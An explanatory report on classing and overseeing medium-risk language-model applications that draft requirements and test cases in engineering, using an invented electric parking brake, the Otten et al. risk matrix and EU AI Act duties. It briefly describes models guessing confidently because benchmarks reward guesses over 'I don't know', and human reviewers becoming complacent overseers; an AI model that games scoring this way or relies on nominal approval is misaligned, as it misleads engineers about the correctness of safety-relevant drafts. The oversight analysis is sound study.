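# Human Review, Explanation and Validation for Medium-Risk Language Model Applications in Engineering Design

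## What language models do in engineering design

Engineering design turns a need into a description complete enough for people to build and test a product. Most of that description is text, and its core is a set of requirements. A requirement states what a system must do or be, in words that allow someone to check it. A commercial aircraft may have tens or even hundreds of thousands of requirements, according to *Challenges in applying large language models to requirements engineering tasks*, a 2024 review by Norheim, Rebentisch and colleagues.

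A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and produces text, code or structured data in response to a prompt, the text that a user or program sends to it. Engineers now use LLMs to draft artefacts, which are work products such as requirements, test cases, models and hazard tables. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026), a risk framework from the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe, rates the drafting of requirements, design proposals and test cases as medium risk because the output shapes the design but people can still check it.

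The following example and its figures are invented. A team at a car-parts supplier is building an electric parking brake, in which a motor clamps the brake pads when the driver presses a switch. The carmaker sends a customer specification. An LLM drafts 200 requirements from it, then 400 test cases from those requirements. A test case sets out the inputs, conditions and expected result used to check whether the product meets a requirement.

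### From needs to tests: the V-model

Engineers often draw a development project as a V. The left arm runs down from the needs of customers and other stakeholders to system requirements, architecture and the detailed design of each part. At the bottom, people write the code and make the hardware. The right arm runs up through tests of single parts, assembled subsystems and the whole product. At each level, engineers use the tests to check the work against what the team wrote at the same height on the left.

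The need behind the parking brake is that a parked car stays where the driver left it. One requirement might read, "The brake shall hold the fully loaded vehicle on a 20% slope." Engineers then specify a motor, a gearbox and control software that give enough clamping force. The matching test case is to put a fully loaded car on a 20% slope, apply the brake and check that the car does not move. The team also maintains traceability, which means recording links from each artefact back to its source and forward to whatever people build or test from it. An engineer who changes the slope figure can use those links to find the motor calculation and the tests that depend on it.

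In *Vee Life Cycle Model*, Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues describe how the team baselines plans and specifications, which means approving a version and putting it under configuration management so that later changes go through a controlled process. Along the left arm of the Vee, the team holds formal reviews, including a system requirements review before detailed design starts and a critical design review before the design is released for building.

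The tests on the right arm cover both verification and validation. In NASA's *SEH 2.0 Fundamentals of Systems Engineering*, a chapter of the agency's handbook, verification means proving that the product complies with each "shall" statement, and validation means showing that it does its intended job in its intended environment. The difference matters a good deal when an LLM writes both the requirements and the tests. Suppose the customer specification requires the brake to hold the car on a 20% slope, but the model's draft says 12%. Test cases derived from the draft will also use 12%, so the brake can pass all of them and still let the car roll on a 20% slope.

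### Why a late discovery costs more

The usual argument is that a great deal of later work depends on each line of a requirement. Changing one sentence can mean a new motor, new software, dozens of new tests and a new manual. NASA's handbook illustrates this with a curve from the US Defense Acquisition University, in which design work accounts for only about 15% of a system's life-cycle cost but commits about 75% of it. The handbook adds that these numbers vary by project.

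In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) estimated how the cost of fixing a requirements error rises in large systems of hardware and software, such as spacecraft and military aircraft. If the fix costs 1 unit during the requirements phase, they estimated that it costs 3 to 8 units in design, 7 to 16 in manufacturing, 21 to 78 in integration and test, and from 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. These ranges are too wide to justify quoting a single multiplier, and one of the three methods behind them used a hypothetical project. Tan, Otto and Wood (2017), in *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, found a similar pattern in company records when they traced missed requirements at a maker of unmanned aircraft. The company revised over half of its concept-phase decisions, and problems it detected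 late required more than ten times the rework.

For software alone, however, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 projects and found that fixing errors later did not take consistently or substantially more effort. The median requirements error took 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in system test, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper also found that nearly every citation for the rule that later fixes take more effort led back to one 1981 book and its related works. The projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months, and the data don't extend past delivery.

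A parking brake is more like the aircraft than the two-month software project. It has tooling, suppliers and, eventually, thousands of units on the road, so correcting a wrong holding force after launch means replacing physical parts. This evidence is too weak to justify using the 1,500 figure in a business case, but it does support checking a requirement while it is still a draft.

### What goes in and what comes out

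An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. In the brake project, the prompt would contain an instruction, part of the customer specification and perhaps a few sample requirements in the house style. If the documents are too long for one prompt, the application can search them and insert only the relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The application therefore includes the model, the prompt template, the documents, the search and the settings, and a change in any of these can alter the output.

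Norheim and colleagues sort the work on requirements into five tasks according to each task's input text and output. The last column applies their scheme to the invented brake.

| Task | Input | Output | Parking brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Stakeholder needs, user reviews, older specifications | Proposed requirements | 200 requirements from the customer specification |
| Translation | A requirement | The same requirement in a template or formal language | The holding requirement in a fixed sentence pattern |
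| Quality assessment | One requirement or a whole set | Ambiguities, conflicts, gaps | Two requirements with different release times |
| Analysis | Requirements | Information for later engineering work | A list of requirements that concern the motor |
| Design | Requirements | Design proposals | Candidate motor and gearbox layouts |

Further along the V, Otten and colleagues add test cases, test scripts, links between tests and requirements, and user manuals.

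Current models do much of this well. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 derived test cases from 43 requirements with a success rate close to 96%. Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo (2026), in *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation*, cite a comparison in which raters judged LLM-written requirements at least as complete as those of human experts. Their survey of the field, from September 2026, also reports that most studies still test research prototypes and that industrial deployment is rare. There is good evidence that a model can produce a strong draft, but much less evidence about what happens to such drafts in real projects.

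*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models as agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Its two benchmarks were not engineering tasks, and newer models have appeared since, but the distinction between capability and reliability also matters to an engineering team that needs the two-hundredth requirement to be as good as the first.

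### Fluent false statements

LLMs sometimes produce statements that read well but are wrong, called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them to training and grading. Most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average, more than "I don't know", so developers who optimise models for such tests end up with models that guess.

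A draft may say "The brake shall release within 0.8 seconds" when the customer specification gives no time limit. The sentence has the form of a good requirement, so a reviewer can tell that the limit was invented only by checking the specification. An omission, something that should be in an artefact but is missing, is even harder to notice. For example, the 200 drafts might contain no requirement for what happens when the battery fails. Perez-Acuna and colleagues make the same point about security work, where reviewers can usually flag an irrelevant requirement but may never return to a missing one.

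### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes in a prompt can change the output a lot, often in unintuitive ways. Otten and colleagues call this prompt brittleness. In *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of traceability, changing "fulfill" to "directly fulfill" notably affected the results.

*Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (Motger, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a larger scale. Five models sorted 625 requirements into functional ones (what the system does) and non-functional ones (how well it must do it). The researchers kept the task and the examples fixed and reworded only the definitions of the two classes, in 9,000 ways. Grammatical features of the wording explained about 40% of the variation in performance. Models did worst with long definitions full of noun compounds and chains of "and", which is a problem because technical standards are written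 this way. All five models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

Large models can be much steadier. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models kept 97–99% accuracy on the American law school admission test under every prompt style tried. But each of those questions has one right answer among a few options, while drafting 200 requirements involves hundreds of small choices about what to include. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), which is closer to the drafting task, models had to pick a top-20 list of genes from a fixed table. For some models, two similar prompts produced lists with hardly any overlap, even though each prompt gave nearly the same list every time. Part of the mismatch may come from a slight difference in the two prompts' instructions, but the brake team still cannot learn what a colleague's version of a prompt would produce by running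 its own version ten times.

### Different answers on repeated runs

Most applications choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes different outputs from the same prompt to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the shape of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the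 text may then differ. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the computation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch. However, users cannot choose which batch their prompts join.

How much results vary between runs depends on what is measured. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5's success rate stayed near 96% over three runs, but the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for 10 of the 43 requirements. Perez-Acuna and colleagues pooled 24 runs of older models and recovered all 72 valid security requirements, along with 111 hallucinations. Single configurations found fewer than half of the 72 on average.

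Rabanser and colleagues score a system's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. A system that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are predictable. The score falls to 0.64 at *p* = 0.9 and to zero at *p* = 0.5. Princeton reports on its page of key findings that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

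### Changes between model versions

A team that uses a model over the internet does not control the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may install a new version under the same name, so outputs can change even when the user changes nothing. *TraceLLM* lists such updates among the factors its researchers could not control, and *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) counts time-related factors as critical to performance. These warnings describe how outputs could change, but they include no figure for how much the brake team's drafts would change. But car projects run for years, so the model that drafts a late change to the requirements may well differ from the one that drafted the original 200.

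### Two meanings of "validation"

People who write about LLMs in engineering use "validation" for two activities besides the product validation in NASA's handbook. Otten and colleagues use both senses in one paragraph, writing that medium-risk uses need "explicit validation steps before deployment" and that "human validation remains possible" for them.

Application validation means testing the whole LLM application for its intended task before engineers may use it. The brake team could run the application on specifications from finished projects, where experts have already agreed what the requirements should be, and count the errors and omissions. One good demonstration would not be enough. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) treats each output as a sample from a random process and calls for reporting the expected quality, how much quality varies between runs, and how precisely both can be estimated from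 the available runs. The result holds for one combination of model, prompt and settings, so the application needs to be validated again when the model version changes.

Output review means that a person checks an individual artefact before the project adopts it. Engineers say there is a human in the loop when nothing takes effect without that person's approval.

Application validation and output review cannot replace each other. If validation shows that 95% of drafted requirements are correct, the team should expect about ten wrong ones among its 200, but only a review of each draft can find them. Output review comes too late to show that the application regularly leaves out failure conditions, because each reviewer looks at the requirements that exist. It is also slow, since the 600 drafts for the brake would take 50 hours at five minutes per artefact.

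How much the model's variability matters also depends on output review. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in the model from variation in the engineering process, and argues that a process can be controlled without every LLM run being repeatable, as long as there is control over what enters the official record. If an engineer checks the holding requirement, corrects its value from 12% to 20% and baselines it, a different draft from a later run does not affect the project. But if the engineer approves the requirement without looking at the specification, the error becomes part of the baseline.

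## How an application is classed as medium risk

An engineering company may use LLMs for tasks ranging from tidying meeting notes to writing test cases, and it cannot check every use equally thoroughly. The LLM Risk Assessment Framework, which Otten and colleagues published in February 2026, helps it decide which uses need the most checking. A team rates an application for autonomy (how much the LLM does alone) and impact (how much harm a wrong output could do), then finds the risk class where the two ratings meet in a matrix. The risk class is the company's own judgement and is separate from the legal categories of the EU AI Act.

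### Autonomy and impact

Otten and colleagues modelled their four autonomy levels on SAE J3016, a standard that grades automated driving by how much the human driver still has to do. The brake examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the LLM does | What the person does | Parking brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Assisted | Improves the user's input and stays within it | Keeps full control | Rewrites one requirement in clearer words |
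| 1 Guided | Suggests ideas or actions that go beyond the input | Approves each one before it takes effect | Proposes a noise limit for the motor, which an engineer accepts or rejects |
| 2 Supervised | Completes a defined task alone | Monitors and intervenes when necessary | Drafts all 200 requirements while an engineer keeps an eye on the results |
| 3 Fully automated | Acts and decides alone | Nothing | Drafts requirements that go to the motor supplier unread |

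The human is in charge at levels 0 and 1, but from level 2 the AI is in charge and people oversee it or step in.

The levels of driving automation are a popular model for such scales, and both *Augmenting software engineering with AI* (2024) and *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) adapt them to software work. The comparison has a weakness when the output is text, because nothing on the page shows a supervisor that a requirement is missing, whereas a driver can see a car drift out of its lane.

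The impact rating has three levels. At low impact, a wrong output has minimal or reversible consequences. At medium impact, the output affects the system or the engineering work indirectly, and a mistake can pass into later steps and raise costs or harm performance, safety or quality. At high impact, the LLM directly influences the system's design or behaviour, or its use of sensitive or compliance-relevant data.

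Otten and colleagues relate the impact and autonomy ratings to safety standards such as ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles. Engineers applying that standard to a parked car rolling away would rate severity (how badly it could hurt someone), exposure (how often the car stands on a slope) and controllability (whether somebody can still prevent the harm, for instance by pressing the foot brake). Impact corresponds to severity, and autonomy corresponds to controllability because it determines how far a person can still correct the model. Exposure corresponds to the frequency or scale of LLM use, but the matrix has no axis for it, so an application that drafts ten requirements a year can end up in the same class as one that drafts ten thousand.

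The matrix also leaves out the model's error rate. This omission is easier to defend, because the class determines how much evidence a team has to gather, and the error rate is part of that evidence. As a result, changing the workflow can change the class, but switching to a better model does not. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) similarly separate the model from how it is used. They treat autonomy as a design decision and describe one example agent, with the same model and tools, at each of five levels defined by the user's role.

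### What each class demands

The matrix combines four autonomy levels with three impact levels, and risk rises as both ratings increase. Otten and colleagues describe the four risk classes as follows.

| Class | Typical combination | Safeguards | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Low autonomy and low impact | Standard quality management, with a human in the loop for plausibility checks | Documentation support, retrieval |
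| Low | Moderate autonomy or limited impact | Continuous monitoring and explanation features | Summarisation, requirement consistency checks, design review assistants |
| Medium | Medium to high autonomy and moderate to high impact | Validation before deployment, explanation features, a human in the loop | Requirement generation, design proposals, test case derivation |
| High | High autonomy and influence on critical or safety-relevant aspects | Comprehensive validation, fallback mechanisms, robust explanation features, human oversight at all times | Outputs that directly affect configurations, control logic or verification results |

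Medium-risk applications "require explicit validation steps before deployment". Otten and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that these applications "integrate explainable AI features to justify reasoning paths". They call it "crucial" to have a human in the loop, who confirms that the generated artefacts are correct and traceable. For low risk, they only recommend the safeguards. For high risk, they add technical barriers against uncontrolled actions by the model and an assurance process similar to a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use.

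The requirements checker, one of two worked cases, shows how the ratings combine. It is an LLM application that checks whether requirements are complete, consistent and clear, flags problems and proposes new wording. Its autonomy is rated as guided because the user must approve every change. Its impact is rated as medium because a changed requirement can affect later decisions. Together, these ratings make the application low risk. Otten and colleagues justify this by saying that a user who stays in charge ensures continuous monitoring and that any deviation is "detected immediately".

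That justification applies only to changes the checker proposes. If two brake requirements give different release times and the checker misses the conflict, the engineer receives no proposed change to review and so has no reason to look for the conflict.

The other case is a legal assessment system. People with little legal training describe a situation, and the system decides whether a particular law applies. They cannot verify the answer, so the system's autonomy level is "fully automated". If the system misses a law that applies, the company may break it and lose money or damage its reputation, so the impact is high. Together, the two ratings make the application high risk. Otten and colleagues add that a company may have to bring back human oversight, for instance by having a legal expert verify each output before anyone relies on it.

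### Classing the parking brake generator

The brake team's application reads the customer specification and drafts 200 requirements in one go. An engineer monitors the output and steps in when something looks wrong. This is supervised operation, and Otten and colleagues give generating requirement sets as an example.

The impact is at least medium because a wrong slope figure affects the choice of motor, the gearbox and the tests. The requirements checker was rated medium for the same reason. Supervised autonomy and medium impact fit the description of the medium-risk class, which lists requirement generation as an example. Deriving the 400 test cases is also in this class.

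The impact is arguably not high, because engineers still turn each requirement into a motor and a control program, so the LLM influences the product indirectly. There is also a case for high impact, since a parking brake is a safety system and its requirements shape its design. If the team let the application write the clamping force straight into the control software, its output would directly affect control logic, which is one of the marks of the high-risk class.

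Whether an LLM's influence is direct or indirect therefore depends partly on whether a person works between the LLM and the product. Autonomy measures much the same thing, so the influence and autonomy ratings are less independent than a matrix makes them appear.

### How approval can lower the class

Suppose the team changes the software so that each draft appears on its own and enters the requirements database only after an engineer approves it. This adds the human in the loop that medium risk calls for. But Otten and colleagues define guided use by explicit approval of each output, and guided use with medium impact is classed as low risk, as with the requirements checker. Meeting this requirement for medium-risk applications therefore moves the generator into the low-risk class.

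The drop matters because validation before deployment is no longer mandatory, and approving drafts one at a time cannot replace it.

Otten and colleagues list "automated requirement generation" as medium risk but don't specify the approval step, so a team could defend either class. It is safer to class the generator before counting any approval step, then record that step as a safeguard.

A different definition of autonomy would also leave the generator's rating unchanged. In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of autonomy. A "suggestive assistant" becomes a "delegated executor" when it carries out the task and produces the main artefact. They applied the scale to a tool in which several LLM agents work with one human user. A product-owner agent writes the requirements, and developer and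 tester agents send it suggestions. Hasan and colleagues rate the product-owner agent as a delegated executor, even though the user approves its requirements, and the two advisers as suggestive assistants. When the agents later rank the requirements, the advisers write their own ranked lists and become delegated executors too. This illustrates the scale on a single tool and doesn't show that the levels predict errors. For the brake team, the scale's advantage is that an approval button would not change the generator's rating.

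### Approval is stronger than supervision

A supervised generator does not meet the medium-risk demands as it stands, because its supervisor can intervene but does not have to approve each draft, as a human in the loop would. If the brake team's reviewer is ill for a week, a system with a human in the loop holds its drafts until the reviewer returns, while a supervised one puts them into the project unreviewed.

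An older scale makes this distinction clearly. Sheridan and Verplank devised ten levels of automation in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea machines, and *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (Feldt, de Oliveira Neto and Torkar, 2018) applied them to software engineering. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the computer decides, and the human can veto the decision before it takes effect. Hasan and colleagues match their delegated executor to both levels, so their scale doesn't clearly separate approval from veto, although it handles the approval button well.

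*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, treats drafting followed by review as a separate category. The LLM generates code, a report or a set of parameters, and a person reviews it before anyone executes it. The framework of Otten and colleagues has no such level, which is why requirement generation doesn't fit clearly into either guided or supervised. A team can work around this by recording, next to the class, what happens to a draft that nobody reviews.

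### What "validation before deployment" covers

The phrase more likely refers to application validation than to output review. Otten and colleagues write that the legal system itself must undergo comprehensive validation, and they compare deployment in the high-risk class to developing a safety case, which engineers do for whole systems. If so, a medium-risk application needs application validation before engineers start using the generator, and then output review of every requirement it drafts. A team that took the phrase to mean output review would skip application validation and could believe it had complied.

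Neither reading has a defined threshold for passing. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not yet include methods for measuring an application's maturity, and they call for further research to validate and refine the framework. They support it with the two worked cases, which cannot show whether two teams would put the same application in the same class or whether applications in a higher class cause more harm.

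### Whether the reviewer can check the output

In the legal case, Otten and colleagues treat the system as fully automated because the person who presumably reads its answer cannot judge it. The autonomy rating therefore depends on the reviewer's knowledge as well as on the workflow. By the same reasoning, if a new engineer approves brake requirements without knowing the customer specification, the approval is only nominal, and rating the system as guided would understate its autonomy.

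Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, account for this problem with a separate rating. Their IAO taxonomy classes LLM uses in the engineering of safety-critical systems by autonomy, impact and the observability of the generated artefacts. If observability means how easily a person can see what is wrong with an artefact, the extra rating would distinguish a wrong slope figure from a missing requirement for battery failure, two brake errors that the matrix treats alike.

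Time limits what a reviewer can check as well. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) also divide applications along two axes, the significance of an AI failure and the amount of AI autonomy, into four regions. In regions three and four, a failure could significantly affect safety or security. In region three, people can verify the output before anyone acts on it, and possible uses include aids to the design of safety systems. In region four, verification may be technically possible but not within a reasonable time.

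The brake generator resembles the design aids in region three, although it is not a nuclear application. Its 600 drafts need 50 hours of review. If the schedule allows only ten, each draft gets one minute, and the application has in practice moved towards region four without any change to the software.

In the framework of Otten and colleagues, approval by a person helps to lower the risk class. The regulators, by contrast, give a design aid in region three high failure significance however well people can check it. They ask for a robust verification process because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. They also warn that people can become complacent when a system usually works well, until the human "is no longer an effective backup". This warning casts doubt on the assumption behind the requirements checker's low rating, that a user who must approve each change will detect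 deviations immediately.

*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) takes the more relaxed view that regulated industries need no new category for LLMs used as authoring aids. It argues that engineers there already use tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, provided that qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. It would also make a named person responsible for every statement that enters the engineering record, which is more than Otten and colleagues require. The argument is convincing for an engineer who drafts a few requirements a day with an LLM. It is weaker for the brake team, because making someone responsible for 600 drafts does not give that person time to check them all.

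### Other ways to rate the same application

The AI-SEAL taxonomy of Feldt and colleagues would place the brake generator quite differently. It classifies applications by the point at which a team applies AI, the type of AI, and the ten levels of automation. The process point covers AI that supports development without directly changing the code, the product point covers AI that changes the source code, and the runtime point covers AI that acts while the software is running. Risk rises in that order because people have less and less time to intervene. The brake generator produces requirements, so it would sit at the process point, where the risk is lowest. Feldt and colleagues also argue that whether a team applies AI to requirements or to design matters little for risk.

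*Cross-Functional AI Task Forces (X-FAITs) for AI Transformation of Software Organizations* (2025) still uses the taxonomy for risk management but notes that it predates much of generative AI. The medium rating from Otten and colleagues is the better guide for a product with a motor and a gearbox, because a wrong slope figure can affect thousands of cars without ever entering the source code.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged adoption of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines two usage levels for AI that engineers use only while developing a safety-related system. Level B1 applies if the function they develop can make automated decisions, and B2 if it cannot. An LLM used to develop a brake that clamps only when the driver presses a switch would probably be B2, or B1 if the brake clamps by itself when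 the car stops. The level therefore depends on how independently the brake acts, whereas Otten and colleagues rate how independently the LLM acts.

The classification then combines the usage level with one of three technology classes. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no known methods reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models, which include LLMs, are more likely to fall into Class II or III. For an LLM in Class III, the report offers no set of safeguards comparable to the three that Otten and colleagues list for medium risk.

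The scheme may change because ISO/IEC plans a successor series, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The comment period for part 3 closed in April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers AI used to design, develop and verify safety-related functions.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) offers a numerical method for classifying AI agents that organisations build for themselves. Assessors score up to twelve dimensions of risk from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and average those that apply. Because an average can hide a serious problem (eleven scores of 1 and one 3 average about 1.17), the method also uses the highest single score in setting the final tier. It rates autonomy using the five levels of Feng and colleagues, counting levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. Numerical scores make ratings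 easier to compare and audit, but assessors still have to judge whether a dimension deserves a 2 or a 3.

An application can also be examined without being put in a class. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in how people and machines control a process. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, uses it to identify risks in how LLM tools behave and how people interact with them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to AI tools that carry out safety analysis, and treats the LLM, the automatic validators, the gate that releases results and the engineer on call as parts of one system.

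For the brake generator, such an analysis might show that an engineer could approve a draft without opening the customer specification. The team could respond by displaying the source passage beside each draft. The matrix does not produce such specific findings, but a team can fill it in during a meeting, while STPA takes a lot of skilled work. It makes sense to sort all of a company's LLM applications with the matrix and use STPA only for those rated medium or high risk.

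## What laws, regulators and professional bodies require

The brake team chooses its own risk class, so calling the generator medium risk creates no legal duty. Enforceable duties come from legislation, engineering licensing laws and the rules of professional bodies. Regulators and agencies also publish proposals, handbooks and policy statements, which show what an authority is likely to expect but are not legally binding.

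Most of the new rules concern AI inside a product or AI that makes decisions about people. Engineers use the brake generator to design a product that may contain no AI, so it fits neither category.

### How the EU AI Act defines high risk

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has no medium tier. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The limited level is about transparency, for instance telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. An application that Otten and colleagues class as medium risk can therefore fall near the bottom of the Act's scale.

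Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require a third party to assess the product's conformity. The second is when the system is for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring.

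Much depends on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined when it amended the Act in July 2026. A safety component is a component of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction may endanger people's health and safety or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such dangers. The provider of the system, usually the company that develops it, determines the intended purpose.

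Suppose the parking brake contained a small neural network that estimated the slope and decided how hard to clamp. It would fulfil a safety function because its purpose would be to stop the car rolling away. A second network that only made the motor quieter would normally be excluded, because the new Article 6(1a) exempts systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as convenience and performance optimisation. Under Article 6(1b), the exemption does not apply if the system's failure would endanger people, for example by reducing the clamping force.

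### Why a drafting tool usually falls outside

The requirements generator is not installed in the car, so it is hard to call it a component of the brake. It is also not itself a vehicle, a lift or a medical device. Even if an LLM wrote the brake's control program, the finished brake would normally run conventional code and contain no AI system that the product route could cover.

The counterargument, which is weak, rests on Article 6(1b)'s reference to "AI systems the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety". Read literally, this could include a generator that writes 12% where the customer specified 20%. But the paragraph is an exception to the exclusion for convenience and similar functions, and the definition still requires a component. The European Union also explains in the amending regulation's preamble that the old definition risked extending the high-risk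 class too far, and this reading would extend it further by including every tool whose errors could reach a product.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) were open for consultation from 19 May to 23 June 2026, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that, under the draft, only the AI Act's own definition of a safety component counts for the product route, whatever the term means in other product laws. Legislators signed a new definition of the term on 8 July, after the consultation closed, so a company should check any example in the draft against the amended text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

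Annex III is easier to rule out because it does not list engineering design. Its eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The infrastructure entry covers safety components in the management and operation of infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply, so a tool that drafts requirements for a new substation would probably fall outside it.

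The employment entry could apply to the brake team if the company used an AI system to judge its reviewers by how many drafts they approved per hour, because monitoring and evaluating workers is a listed use. The generator's own status would not change. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document that assessment before putting the system on the market or into service.

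The law applies to the brake whatever the generator's status. UN Regulation No. 13-H, on the braking of passenger cars, requires the parking brake to hold a laden car on a 20% slope. A brake built to the mistaken 12% figure would fail that test no matter who or what wrote the requirement, but the team would find out only after building it.

### The duties that remain

Two parts of the Act can apply to the brake team even if its system is not classified as high-risk. The first is Article 4, on AI literacy, which originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Since July 2026, companies must instead take measures to support the development of AI literacy, taking account of people's technical knowledge and the context in which they use the system. The European Union states explicitly that companies do not have to guarantee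 that any individual reaches a particular level. For the brake team, a sensible measure would be a training session in which reviewers look for an invented release time and a missing battery requirement in real drafts.

The other is Article 50(2), which requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as artificially generated, in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The exception for standard editing help would more readily cover a tool that tidies a sentence than one that writes 200 requirements. A supplier that builds its own generator on a bought model may count as a provider and should check whether the duty applies to it. The mark is not evidence that the slope figure is correct.

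### What Article 14 would demand

If the generator were high-risk, Article 14 would require its provider to design it so that people could oversee it effectively while using it. The July amendments did not change this article. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes to the Act.

The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies and interpret outputs correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to stop the system. The article also requires them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For the brake generator, this might mean a list of known weaknesses, the source passage beside each draft, a reject button and a way to halt a run. Article 26 also requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary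 competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 requires a person to approve each output only for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A generator that a person supervises without approving each output might therefore satisfy the article but fall short of the human in the loop that Otten and colleagues call for. The Act is more specific than their framework about testing. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, although providers choose the numbers. A team could apply the same rule when validating an application by deciding, before the first trial, how many wrong or missing requirements it will tolerate.

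Even the neural network inside the brake would not come directly under Article 14, because vehicle approval law is in Section B of Annex I, along with civil aviation law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to high-risk systems in Section B products. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for the sector. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to Section B as well and told the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

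The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I, sixteen and twelve months later than first planned, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

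### Aviation rules in preparation

Aviation is an example of a Section B industry turning the Act into its own rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) begins with four levels of AI, based on the relationship between the system and its human end user. It set them out in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The last column of the table gives the closest match to each level in Otten and colleagues' framework.

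| EASA level | What the AI does | Closest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | None |
| 1 Augmentation and assistance | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions | Assisted or guided |
| 2 Cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight | Supervised |
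| 3 Advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Fully automated |

The match is loose because EASA's examples are mostly operational, such as assisting aircrew and air traffic controllers. A pilot has to respond within seconds, but an engineer can leave a doubtful requirement until the next morning.

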